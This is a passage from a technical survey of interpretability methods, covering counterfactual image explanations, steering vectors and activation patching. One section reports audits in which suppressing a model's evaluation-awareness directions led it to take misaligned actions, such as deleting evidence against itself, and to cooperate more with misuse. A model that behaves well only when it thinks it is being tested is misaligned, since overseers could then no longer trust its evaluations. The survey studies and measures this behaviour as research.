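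These images also exposed a shortcut. When Boreiko and colleagues turned images of other objects into Granny Smith apples, letter-like shapes kept appearing. They found watermarks on 90 of the 1,300 Granny Smith training images, 53 of them from one photo agency. They then added that agency's watermark to the test images and measured precision, the share of images labelled "Granny Smith" that actually show one.

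| Model | Accuracy on ordinary photographs | Precision, no watermark | Precision, watermark added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 57.5% | 61.1% | 43.8% |
| Standard ResNet-50 | 76.0% | 90.3% | 53.2% |
| EfficientNet-B7, trained with far more images | 86.6% | 90.3% | 68.3% |

A watermark can also make a network less accurate overall, and it lowered the standard ResNet-50's accuracy by nearly 14 points. The last model is therefore the most convincing case, because its overall accuracy fell by only 2.5 points while its precision for Granny Smiths fell by 22 points.

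### Readable changes from a diffusion model

A bank or hospital usually wants an explanation of the model it already has. ACE, the method introduced in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2023), leaves the classifier's parameters unchanged and puts a filter in front of it.

1. Add a little noise to the image and remove it with a diffusion model, which tends to erase fine adversarial patterns.
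2. Give the filtered image to the classifier, and use PGD to change the unfiltered image until the classifier gives the chosen answer.
3. Mark the regions that changed most, restore the original photograph everywhere else, and use the diffusion model to blend the two.

The last step is necessary because the filter makes changes of its own. For example, when the researchers targeted a smile, the filter also changed the person's hair, which they consider irrelevant to the classifier's decision.

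ACE changed the classifier's answer for more than 99% of portraits in tests on smiling and age. Its success rate on ImageNet was lower and depended on the distance function. It was 47% or 81% for zebras and sorrel horses, and 85% or 97% for two breeds of cat.

*DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2024) runs the whole search inside Stable Diffusion, an image generator that turns random noise and a text description into an image. The method finds the noise and settings that reproduce a given photograph, then adjusts them by gradient ascent to raise the classifier's confidence in the target class, with a penalty for changing the background. Because the generator produces every image in the search, most of them look natural.

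In a user study, people judged 76.0% of the DiG-IN images realistic and found meaningful features of the target class in 81.3%. For an earlier diffusion method that needs a robust classifier, the figures were 40.4% and 63.7%. These ratings measure how good the images look, and the example with 10,000 faint inputs shows that a convincing image can still misrepresent the classifier.

### Whether the pictures explain the original model

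One objection to the first approach is that it explains a different model. Its counterfactuals come from a robust network, so they can't show how much the original network depends on fragile features. Freiesleben raises a related concern about substitute models, which may be good enough for an attack but not faithful enough for an explanation.

The watermark experiment is a good partial answer. Boreiko and colleagues used the robust network to form a hypothesis, then tested it by altering ordinary photographs and giving them to standard networks. The test supports a claim about the standard networks regardless of where the hypothesis came from. But this procedure finds only shortcuts that both kinds of network use. If a standard heron classifier depended on the camera's compression grid and the robust version didn't, the robust version's counterfactuals would show plumage and give an auditor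 no reason to test the grid.

With a diffusion model, the auditor explains the right classifier but can't easily tell which changes come from it. Augustin and colleagues avoided generators in their 2020 work because they wanted the classifier itself to learn which changes are meaningful. The problem is especially clear in DiG-IN. To turn a dog into a cat, the method first replaces "dog" with "cat" in a description of the photograph, so Stable Diffusion draws a cat before the classifier has any influence. Whiskers in the final image may therefore come from Stable Diffusion alone.

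DiG-IN notes that the classifier often has low confidence in these starting images, so the later optimization must contribute something. An auditor could compare the images before and after that optimization, since only the difference between them can come from the classifier. But the generator also shapes that difference, and may add whatever usually accompanies the change.

Tests on real photographs provide better support because no diffusion model has altered the images. Jeanneret and colleagues noticed that many counterfactuals from "young" to "old" included a frown. They photographed one person with and without a frown in the same setting, and the classifier's answer changed from "young" to "old" when the person frowned. Other counterfactuals suggested that high cheekbones could produce the answer "smiling", and the classifier gave that answer for an unsmiling person with high cheekbones.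 Red make-up on the cheeks made it more confident in that answer. These tests used only a few photographs.

Augustin and colleagues ran a similar check on CLIP. They generated images to maximize disagreement between CLIP and an ordinary ImageNet classifier, and CLIP called stone bridges "steel arch bridge" and waffles "waffle iron". They then retrieved real photographs of arch bridges and waffles, and CLIP made the same mistakes. It also misclassified 14% of ImageNet's test photographs of viaducts as steel arch bridges.

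A generator can also help remove a feature from a photograph. In a picture of a fiddler crab, DiG-IN reduced the activation of a unit associated with sand while trying to keep the crab unchanged. The sand disappeared, and the classifier's confidence in "fiddler crab" fell from 0.93 to 0.04. Increasing the unit's activation from 2.24 to 5.74 raised the confidence to 0.99. An earlier method that changes the pixels directly pushed the same unit to 9.76, yet confidence in "fiddler crab" fell to zero. So activating the unit strongly didn't guarantee the effect it seems to have in natural images. Removing the sand comes closer to testing whether the classifier relies on it, although the edit may have changed other things too.

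### Readable images without a robust model or a generator

In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) obtained natural-looking images from standard versions of CLIP, without adversarial training or an image generator. They represent the image as a sum of components at different resolutions, from a single colour up to the full 224 by 224 pixels, and optimize all of them together to match a phrase. At each step they average the gradient over 32 randomly shifted copies of the image with added noise.

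The components make broad patterns develop much faster than fine ones, although the full-resolution component can still represent any fine pattern. A step along the gradient moves the single-colour component by the sum of the gradients at all 50,176 positions. If most of these gradients point towards brighter, the sum is large and the whole picture brightens quickly. If they alternate between brighter and darker from pixel to pixel, they cancel out.

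In a comparison on one image, optimizing the pixels directly produced adversarial noise. Adding random alterations and an ensemble of three CLIP models gave the image some structure, and using components at several resolutions made it coherent. One CLIP model was enough for good results, but some worked badly for no obvious reason. Fort and Whitaker have no complete theory of why the method works.

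The same search can start from a photograph. Fort and Whitaker added snow to a road scene and a volcano to its background while keeping the layout. They also reconstructed pictures from the 512 numbers that CLIP computes for an image, and recovered the main objects, colours and composition. A preference for broad patterns contains no information about what a volcano looks like, so this must come from CLIP. The images are therefore better evidence about CLIP than similar ones from Stable Diffusion would be.

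Fort and Whitaker show that readable and noise-like images can both match the same phrase, and that the design of the search largely determines which one appears. So when ascent on a standard model produces only static, that doesn't show that the model has learned nothing about visible objects. Fort and Whitaker accept Ilyas and colleagues' view that both kinds of pattern are predictive, so their method doesn't show that the noise is an artifact. Nor does it show that CLIP relies on the visible patterns in ordinary photographs.

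Some of the choices that improve these images also remove information about the model. Fort and Whitaker often gave a negative weight to the phrase "Optical Character Recognition", because otherwise the name of the requested subject tended to appear as text in the picture. The lettering spoils the image, but an auditor would want to see it, since it suggests that CLIP can respond to a written word as it does to the object the word names.

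## What steering vectors show about a model

A steering vector changes the activations inside a model, usually a language model, whereas feature visualizations and counterfactuals change the model's input. If adding a vector makes a model's answers more honest, the model may represent honesty along that direction.

### The mean-difference recipe

The most common way to compute a steering vector is to average differences between activations. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) do this in four steps in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*.

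1. Collect questions with two possible answers, labelled A and B, of which only one shows the behaviour of interest.
2. Run the model on each question twice, once with each answer, and record one layer's activations at the answer letter.
3. For each question, subtract the activations for the other answer from those for the answer that shows the behaviour, then average over all questions.
4. While the model responds to a new question, multiply this average by a chosen strength and add it to the same layer's activations.

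In symbols,

v = average of [ h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻) ]

h′ = h + λv

where h stands for the layer's activations, y⁺ is the answer that shows the behaviour, y⁻ is the other answer and λ is the strength. A negative λ steers away from the behaviour.

Averaging should remove whatever is unrelated to the behaviour. Tan and colleagues had about 400 training questions for most behaviours, and averaging 400 differences shrinks unrelated variation about twentyfold. But averaging does not remove a difference that always accompanies the behaviour. If the honest answers were also consistently longer, the vector would contain length as well as honesty.

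### The argument from success

A steering vector is more likely to represent something than the coloured noise added to the panda image. The vector is a difference between activations that the model produces on ordinary text, so that difference exists before anyone intervenes. The experimenter also names the behaviour in advance and computes the vector without measuring its effect on the output, so the vector can't have been optimised to exploit a weakness. If adding the vector produces the named behaviour on new prompts, and subtracting it produces the opposite, the simplest explanation is that later layers use this direction to represent the concept.

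*From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) reports that a steering vector can increase or decrease the use of analogies in the language model Gemma-2-9B-IT. Adding the vector raised the analogy score from 2.74 to 3.53. Subtracting it on prompts that invite analogies lowered the score from 3.22 to 2.41. The vector also increased the use of analogies in creative writing that didn't call for them, without making the text less fluent.

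Ordinary prompts can have an effect similar to that of steering, as the instruction to love cats did in the work on subliminal learning. In that case at least, steering imitates something the model also does without steering.

The argument depends on the effect being specific and predictable, and for many vectors it is neither.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

Tan and colleagues tested steering vectors for 40 sets of questions, most of them about opinions and personality traits, in Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. For each question, they took the model's raw score for the answer that shows the behaviour and subtracted its raw score for the other answer. They repeated this with the vector applied at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the differences. They call the slope of this line steerability. A slope of 2 means each extra unit of strength raises the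 difference by 2.

The slopes varied widely within each set. In several sets, almost half the questions had a negative slope, so steering towards the behaviour made the model less likely to choose it on those questions. Averaging hides this. If half the questions have a slope of 2 and half have a slope of −1, the average is 0.5 and the vector appears to work.

Some of the variation depended on which letter or word stood for the behaviour. In one set the vector worked better when the intended answer was B, and in another when it was A. Tan and colleagues had assigned the letters at random, so an unbalanced training set can't explain this. They conclude that a vector may not correspond to the intended concept at all.

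In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) devised a way to test whether a steering vector represents an answer's meaning or its letter. They used multiple-choice questions about whether an action is taboo, normal or expected in a given situation. They built vectors while A meant taboo, B meant normal and C meant expected, then reassigned the letters and applied the same vectors. A vector that represents "expected" should now favour whichever letter has that meaning, while one that represents the letter C should still favour C.

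The table gives the average shift in the model's preference over four models, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of the same length.

| Meanings of A, B and C | Shift towards the original letter | Shift towards the intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

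The original letter had more influence than the meaning in all five rearrangements they tried. Their method made this result likely, because each letter had only one meaning while they built the vectors. On a different set of moral judgements, steering followed the meaning more than the letter. But the first row of the table looks the same whether a vector represents the letter or the meaning, and many studies report only that row.

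A small part of a steering vector can also account for most of its effect. Gao and colleagues isolated a component that strongly affects the scores of the answer letters. It made up 15.4% of the vector's squared length but produced 96.3% of the shift towards the original letter.

### Predicting which vectors will work

If a direction represents a behaviour well, the activation differences between the paired answers used to compute it should point in similar directions. Braun (2025) tested this in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, using 36 sets of questions with Llama-2-7B-Chat. Steering was more reliable when these differences were closely aligned and when the activations for the two kinds of answer were well separated along the vector. Braun suggests that steering fails when a single straight direction is a poor approximation of how the model represents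 the behaviour.

Braun also found that seven ways of writing the training prompts produced vectors that pointed in distinct directions but steered about equally well. This makes it hard to speak of a single honesty direction. The vectors may share a component that produces the steering effect, but if so, much of each vector has little to do with the behaviour.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the comparison to six newer models and 38 sets of questions. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

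squared distance between the two average activations ÷ total variance within the two groups

Within each model, the ratio's correlation with steerability was between 0.69 and 0.82. In simulated activations, where the true direction of a feature was known, the ratio had a correlation of 0.91 with how closely the mean difference matched that direction, and almost none with how much the features overlapped. A vector that steers badly may therefore be a poor estimate of a direction that does exist, so its failure is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

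Vector length may account for some of the correlation, since a longer vector gives a bigger push at the same λ. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that giving vectors the same length removed much of the difference in their strength. But length can't easily explain all of the correlation, because Bhattarai and Alhanai also measured how well individual pairs agreed with the vector's direction, ignoring length, and found correlations of 0.63 to 0.82.

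*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no such relationship across 50 behaviours. The separation between positive and negative examples explained 0.2% of the variation in how strongly the model's outputs expressed a trait. This doesn't directly contradict Bhattarai and Alhanai's result, because they measured shifts between two fixed answers and divided the separation by the variation within each group. But an auditor can't assume that a vector with well-separated examples will have the intended effect on free text.

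A steering vector can have a strong effect on behaviour without having the intended one. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) looked for directions along which small changes to a steering vector have especially large effects on behaviour. Steering along these "sharp" directions reversed the intended effect in all 36 conditions tested.

### Activations that no prompt produces

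Even a vector made from natural activations can move a model into a state it never reaches without steering. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that almost surely no prompt exactly reproduces a model's steered activations.

A model has finitely many possible prompts, because each prompt is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary and has a maximum length. Each prompt produces a single point in a layer's activation space at each token position. The space is continuous, so these points leave nearly all of it empty. If we add a random vector to one point, the probability of landing exactly on another is zero.

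A mean-difference vector comes from the model it steers, so it isn't random, and Mishra and colleagues treat the model's parameters θ as the random quantity instead. In their three-step proof, they take any two prompts and define g(θ) as the squared distance between the steered activations of one and the natural activations of the other.

1. In a transformer built from smooth functions, g is real-analytic, which means that it equals its own Taylor series around every point.
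2. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which a random draw from a continuous distribution almost surely misses.
3. A single choice of parameters with g above zero rules out the first possibility. Mishra and colleagues construct such a choice for every type of prompt pair.

Networks start from random parameters, so an exact match has probability zero before training. The proof builds on an earlier result that a finite amount of training doesn't change this. Even a vector designed to force a match at one token almost surely fails to match at the next.

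But the same proof covers almost any shift, no matter how small. Adding a millionth of a steering vector would also produce activations that match no prompt, yet the model would behave as before. The theorem therefore doesn't establish whether steering puts a model into a strange state. That depends on how far the steered activations are from natural ones.

Mishra and colleagues tested whether any prompt could reproduce steered activations in three small models, using one vector for refusal and another for a malicious persona, with ten prompts each. At each position, their search tries every token in the vocabulary to find the one whose activations are closest to the target. When the target was a natural activation, the search recovered the original prompt, with a distance of about zero. When the target was a steered activation, it found no match for even the first token in any model or prompt.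 The closest candidates were still far away, and together they usually spelled out the original prompt. Stronger steering didn't bring the activations closer to a different prompt.

The distance from the original prompt is partly built in, because at the first token it equals the length of the added vector. It is more informative that no other candidate was closer. If steering had turned the activations of one request into those of a differently worded request, the search might have found parts of the second one. But the search assumes that both prompts have the same length and fixes one token at a time, so it examines a tiny fraction of all prompts. Mishra and colleagues also found prompts that led to similar behaviour through text alone, and their activations were no closer to the steered ones, so similar behaviour evidently doesn't require similar internal states.

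These measurements have no baseline for comparison. An auditor would want to know whether the gap is larger than the usual distance between two prompts with similar meanings, but Mishra and colleagues leave the question of closeness to later work.

Other evidence suggests that steering in a straight line can push activations outside the region they naturally occupy. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared the straight-line distance between pairs of activations with the estimated distance along a path that stays near the data. The path was often much longer, as it would be if the activations lay on a curved surface. The estimate uses compressed activations, and the compression may introduce its own distortions. But steering along the estimated curve worked better than a comparable straight-line method, which makes the curvature more credible.

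### A random push of the same length

If adding an "honesty" vector makes a model admit more mistakes, the model may be more honest, or any disturbance to its calculations might have the same effect. An experimenter can tell these explanations apart by adding a random vector of the same length.

In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, a random vector's overlap with any particular feature's direction is typically about 1/√4,096, or 0.016. A random vector of length 10 therefore moves the feature by about 0.16, whereas a vector of the same length pointing along the feature moves it by 10. If both have the same effect on behaviour, the feature probably isn't responsible for that effect.

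In the analogy experiment of *From Geometry to Behavior*, the random vectors left the summary score almost unchanged at about 3.22, while the analogy vector raised it to 3.94.

But random vectors sometimes change a model's behavior. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered the model OLMo towards or away from one category of story event. At the second-highest strength, steering in a random direction lowered the rate of these events by 6.6 percentage points. Compared with that control, steering towards the events raised the rate by 23.7 points and steering away lowered it by 17.8. Compared with the unsteered model, the two effects would be about 17 and 24 points, so the random direction's effect would account for over a quarter of the apparent effect of steering away. The paper used only one random direction and warns that others may behave differently.

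The control should also receive the same tuning as the vector. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026) trained a small component to choose the steering strength for each input and layer. With these learned strengths, even random directions could steer a model on several tasks, although they generally did worse than directions taken from natural activations. The strengths presumably carried much of the information about the task, so successful steering would be weak evidence about the direction.

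A random vector of the same length as the steering vector may not be a strict enough control, because natural activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Moving activations along a random direction in which they hardly ever vary may have little effect on later layers. A stricter control uses random directions with the same pattern of variation as natural activations, as Gao and colleagues did in one experiment, or real features unrelated to the behaviour.

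### Steering against evaluation awareness

Anthropic used the second kind of control when it audited Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. If it behaved well only because it recognized the tests, its good results would be weak evidence of how it would behave in real use. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes how Anthropic tried to check this by suppressing the directions that seemed to represent this recognition.

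The researchers chose 14 vectors. Ten were features from a sparse autoencoder, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". During training, four of these ten had become more active on tests of misbehaviour. Each of the other four vectors was the difference in activations between a single pair of short prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". With only one pair, averaging could not remove incidental differences between the prompts.

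The researchers subtracted one vector at a time, at every token. They adjusted the strength by hand to get the largest visible effect without making the model incoherent, and excluded garbled answers. In the main test, they gave the model 100 invented scenarios in which it could act unethically, such as by deleting evidence against itself.

| Test | Mentioned being tested, unsteered | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, most effective vectors |
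|---|---|---|---|
| Invented scenarios | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | A few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In the invented scenarios, every vector made the model mention testing less often, but most led to misaligned actions in 5% of cases or fewer, and some in none. Ten random autoencoder features of the same length as the chosen ones reduced the mentions less and caused no misaligned actions. This is good evidence that disturbance alone doesn't explain the chosen autoencoder features' effects, but weaker evidence about the four vectors made from pairs of prompts, because Anthropic did not standardize their lengths.

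The control can't show that the vectors work by removing the model's belief that it is in a test. A feature for suspicious content may also make the model wary of dishonest instructions, so suppressing it could increase bad behaviour without changing the model's belief about being tested. In longer simulated conversations, suppressing this feature did make the model more willing to go along with harmful instructions, though the model showed no sign of pursuing harmful goals of its own. Anthropic acknowledges that a vector might mix awareness of tests with ethical behaviour, but considers this less likely because neither the prompts nor the feature labels mention ethics.

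Anthropic also measured the features' activity without steering, to look for evidence that the model relies on them. It ran an earlier version of the model ten times on each of the 100 scenarios. Among the answers that didn't mention testing, the activity of four features predicted good behaviour only slightly better than chance. Their activity on the prompt alone predicted it even less well. So the features may have some influence on the model's natural behaviour, but they explain little of why it behaved well in one run and badly in another.

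The 8–9% rate therefore doesn't estimate how often the model would misbehave in real use. A real situation would change the model's activations through its text, but in this experiment the text still looked like a test while the vector pushed the activations the other way. Mishra and colleagues cite the experiment as a case where the steered state may be one that no prompt could cause. The result is more useful as a warning that ordinary tests may underestimate misbehavior, and Anthropic concludes that it needs more realistic tests.

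Claude Opus 4.5, a later model, responded differently when Anthropic assessed evaluation awareness again. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, steering made the model mention testing less often but had little effect on its rate of misaligned behaviour. Hua, an outside researcher who works on the same problem, guesses that a change in training made the model depend less on thoughts of being tested. But the steering may instead have suppressed only what the model said about tests. Hua would have more confidence in the result if the mentions had fallen to zero. A commenter replied that the vector could cause even that by making the model less inclined to mention testing aloud.

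*Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that suppressing vectors for testing and monitoring made the model cooperate more with misuse but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this awareness has so far had only modest effects on the model's behaviour. So a model can represent the difference clearly without relying on it much.

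### How an average differs from an attack

Like adversarial perturbations, steering vectors are evidence that a model's output is sensitive to a feature, not that the model normally relies on it. They can also unintentionally change overlapping features. But an adversarial attack uses the gradient to find a change that affects the output, while a mean-difference vector is the difference between the average activations of two groups of natural inputs, calculated without regard to its effect on the output.

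In the earlier example, the best classifier weights two equally informative coordinates by 2 and 40. A typical negative input is at (−2, −0.1) and scores −8, and a typical positive input is at (2, 0.1) and scores 8.

The mean difference is (4, 0.2), so adding it to the typical negative example produces the typical positive one. The smallest attack that raises the score by the same amount adds (0.02, 0.40), which produces (−1.98, 0.30). This point resembles neither class, because its first coordinate is still typical of a negative example and its second is four standard deviations above the positive mean.

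This advantage depends on the steering strength. With λ at 3, steering takes the same example to (10, 0.5), which is eight standard deviations beyond the positive mean on both coordinates. Experimenters often have to guess the strength, and steering can move an example well outside the natural data even when the direction was taken from that data.

The two methods also tend to fail in different ways. An attack can find a pattern that strongly affects the model but rarely occurs in natural inputs, while a mean difference can include a common pattern that has no effect on the model. In the heron photographs, the difference between the average activations for herons and egrets would include both grey plumage and the camera's compression grid, if the network detects both. Adding the vector might change the network's classification from egret to heron, but the auditor wouldn't know whether the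 plumage or the grid was responsible.

Trying many layers, strengths and vectors and keeping the most effective combination reintroduces some of the attacker's search. Training the direction itself to produce the effect makes its link to natural data much weaker. Hsu and colleagues found that directions learned by fine-tuning steered models well, but detected the corresponding concepts only slightly better than random directions did.

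## Why directions trained for a large effect overstate what the model uses

Patching a model along a direction that researchers trained to change its answer can change the answer more than patching the full activation at the same place. This happens even when the patch uses only the model's own activations from two ordinary inputs.

### Copying a state from one run to another

Activation patching tests whether activations at one place in a model carry information that affects its answer. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome".

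1. Run the model on the Eiffel Tower sentence (the source) and store the activations at the chosen place.
2. Run it on the Colosseum sentence (the base), but replace the activations at that place with the stored ones.
3. Check whether the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris".

Copying all the activations at a place is called whole-state patching. It involves no training, so it can only pass on what the model itself computed there. But a state holds many features, and researchers often want to know which part of it matters. They can copy only the part along a direction d of length 1:

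h′ = h + (d · Δ) d

where h is the base state and Δ is the source state minus the base state.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which finds such directions by gradient descent. The researcher first proposes an algorithm that the network might follow. In one task, a network receives two pairs of objects and decides whether both pairs match or neither does. The proposed algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. DAS looks for directions that store those intermediate results. It keeps the network's parameters fixed and adjusts the directions until patching along them gives the answer the algorithm would give if the intermediate result had changed.

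The patched network matched the algorithm in up to 100% of cases, while searching over groups of neurons gave at most a 60% match. DAS can therefore find structure spread over many neurons.

A flexible search might also find structure that the network doesn't use. Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on untrained networks that solved the task no better than chance. It failed on small networks but succeeded more often when the hidden layer was far larger than the 16 input numbers. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) let the search bend the activation space as well as rotate it, and matched untrained language models to an algorithm with 100% accuracy. They prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, such a search can match any network to any algorithm. DAS normally only rotates the space, which rules out this extreme, but even a single straight direction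 can mislead.

### A direction made from two unrelated parts

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that has three hidden numbers. For an input x, these are (x, 0, x). The output is twice the second number plus the third, so it equals x. They call the first number disconnected because it varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it is always 0 but would affect the output if it changed.

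Patching either of these two numbers from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 does not change the output. Patching along the direction halfway between them, (1, 1, 0)/√2, does. The two runs differ along this direction because the first number differs, and the patch moves both numbers by half of that difference. The hidden numbers change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the same output as in the run with x = 5, although the network's ordinary calculation goes entirely through the third number.

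Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. In a typical test, the text says that Mary and John went to a store and breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to". The model almost always gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John" as the next word. Earlier research found that the model represents which name came first, and that one MLP layer contributes little to this. An MLP layer processes each word position separately and adds its result to the residual stream, the running total that later layers use. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in that layer to reverse the order of the names, which should make "John" the more probable next word.

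The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name, measured by the difference between the names' raw scores. At 100%, the model has no preference on average, and above 100% it prefers the wrong name.

| What they patched | Reduction in preference | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
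| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The minus sign means that copying the whole MLP layer slightly strengthened the preference for the correct name. Copying only the learned direction within that layer cut the preference almost in half. Removing the disconnected part of the direction, which cannot affect the output by itself, eliminated most of this effect.

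Such directions are easy to find because the layer turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its input have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with a larger effect when they calculated the patch through a copy of the layer with random weights. Such directions therefore seem to exist more because of where the layer is than because of anything the layer learned.

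### The reply from the method's inventors

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the test for illusions can reject a direction that everyone accepts. In the network with three hidden numbers, the third number carries the input to the output, so the direction (0, 0, 1) should pass the test. Wu and colleagues split it into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which doesn't affect the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with only the second part raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so the direction fails the test.

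This result depends on using the remaining part at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues define a patch along a direction of length 1, and rescaling the part to that length gives an output of 5. But the misleading direction then passes the test too, because this network's output depends on only one direction. Neither calculation separates the two directions here, which supports Wu and colleagues' broader point that the test is not a reliable definition of an illusion.

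They also treat a patch that changes 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything. They argue that the reduction in preference can exaggerate a patch's effect, since a fall in the probability of the right answer from 50.5% to 50.25% counts as a reduction of about 50%. GPT-2 Small's preference for the correct name is much stronger than in that example. On average it corresponds to odds of about 33 to 1, and the patch reduces this to roughly 6 to 1. Several components together track name order, so one of them could matter without changing many answers alone.

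If researchers confirmed such effects, Wu and colleagues would treat them as "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion". That seems right about what the model can be made to do, but the learned direction is poor evidence of what produces "Mary" on ordinary sentences, which is what the auditor wants to know. Makelov and colleagues concede that the layer might contain two useful directions whose effects normally cancel out. They think this is unlikely because it would have to happen in almost every MLP layer between two communicating parts of a model.

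Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that several common interventions, including DAS, produce activations outside the natural range. They call this harmless if later layers ignore the difference and "pernicious" if it activates pathways that the model doesn't ordinarily use. Whether it does harm depends on the claim, because a patch through a dormant direction can support a claim about what the model could do and still mislead about what it ordinarily does.

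### How a part can exceed the whole

A direction can overstate an effect without being completely disconnected or dormant. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, derive the general case. Let w be the gradient of the answer with respect to the state. If we ignore curvature (a first-order approximation), patching along d changes the answer by

e(d) = (w · d)(d · Δ)

The first factor is how sensitive the answer is to the direction, and the second is how much the two runs differ along it. For a full set of perpendicular directions, these effects add up to w · Δ, the effect of patching the whole state. Patching one direction can therefore have a larger effect than patching the whole state only if the other directions together move the answer the opposite way.

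For example, suppose w = (1, 0) and Δ = (1, √3). The answer depends only on the first coordinate, which is 1 higher in the source run.

| What is copied | Change in the state | Change in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The whole state | (1, 1.73) | 1.0 |
| The part along (√3/2, 1/2) | (1.5, 0.87) | 1.5 |
| The remainder, along (−1/2, √3/2) | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 |

The best single direction moves the first coordinate by 1.5, further than the source run does. The remainder's −0.5 only removes this overshoot, rather than coming from a separate mechanism that opposes the answer.

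Patching along w gives exactly 1.0, and so does patching along Δ. Only directions between the two exceed the whole, and the largest effect comes from the direction halfway between them. If θ is the angle between w and Δ, the largest effect divided by the whole effect is

½ (1 + 1/cos θ)

which is 1.5 at the 60 degrees in this example. As the angle approaches 90 degrees, the whole effect approaches zero but the best direction's effect does not. At exactly 90 degrees, w can be dormant and Δ disconnected, as in Makelov and colleagues' account.

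### Changing only the training objective

Tanyel and Ayvaz measured the excess in fourteen language models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They began with the last state before the output, where patching the whole state exactly reproduces the source run's answer. DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, a loss that keeps falling as the source answer becomes more probable. Training therefore favours a larger effect even after the patch matches the source run.

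With this loss, the learned direction's effect exceeded the whole-state effect in 1,103 of 1,168 task-model combinations. The median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times the whole-state effect, depending on the model. Tanyel and Ayvaz then kept the starting directions and changed only the loss, to a squared error that is smallest when the patch matches the source run's effect. The new directions' effects differed from that target by a median of 3.0%, so most of the excess came from the original loss.

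The angle between the gradient and the average change of state largely predicts how far a trained direction's effect can exceed the whole-state effect. On tasks with two possible answers, the median angle was 79.7 degrees, for which the formula gives a maximum of about 3.3 times the whole-state effect.

Elsewhere in the network, patching the whole state at one place usually produces only part of the source run's effect. In six small models, DAS trained with cross-entropy produced a larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 places, although the difference was usually small. Training with a squared error aimed at the source run's full effect also exceeded the whole-state effect, because a single place normally contributes less than the full effect. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead aimed the squared error at each place's whole-state effect, the learned effect ended up close to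 that target.

In one case, a small Qwen model judged a film review containing the words "I cherished it". Copying the whole state at "cherished" in layer 10 moved the answer by 9% of the input's total effect, while the learned direction moved it by 86%. Freezing attention, which determines how much each word position draws on the others, reduced the learned direction's effect to about 9%. Most of the extra effect here therefore came from changing which words later calculations drew on.

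A direction can have an outsized effect without being trained. Summed over the places in these models (leaving out the task with two names), the difference between average activations had 0.88 times the whole-state effect, and the average gradient had 0.93 times. The untrained direction halfway between them had 2.11 times the whole-state effect. This is good evidence for the geometric explanation, and it supports the distinction between mean-difference steering vectors and directions chosen for their effect.

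The excess changes how we should read published comparisons. On CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 grammatical tasks, DAS scored a median of 2.1 to 3.1 times as high as whole-state patching, depending on model size. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the released code swapped two sets of word positions, which affected 19 tasks. After they corrected the error, DAS still scored higher than whole-state patching on all 19. CausalGym also reports selectivity, which is a method's score minus its score on a control task with arbitrary labels. By that measure, DAS was no better than whole-state patching on the median task at seven of nine model sizes.

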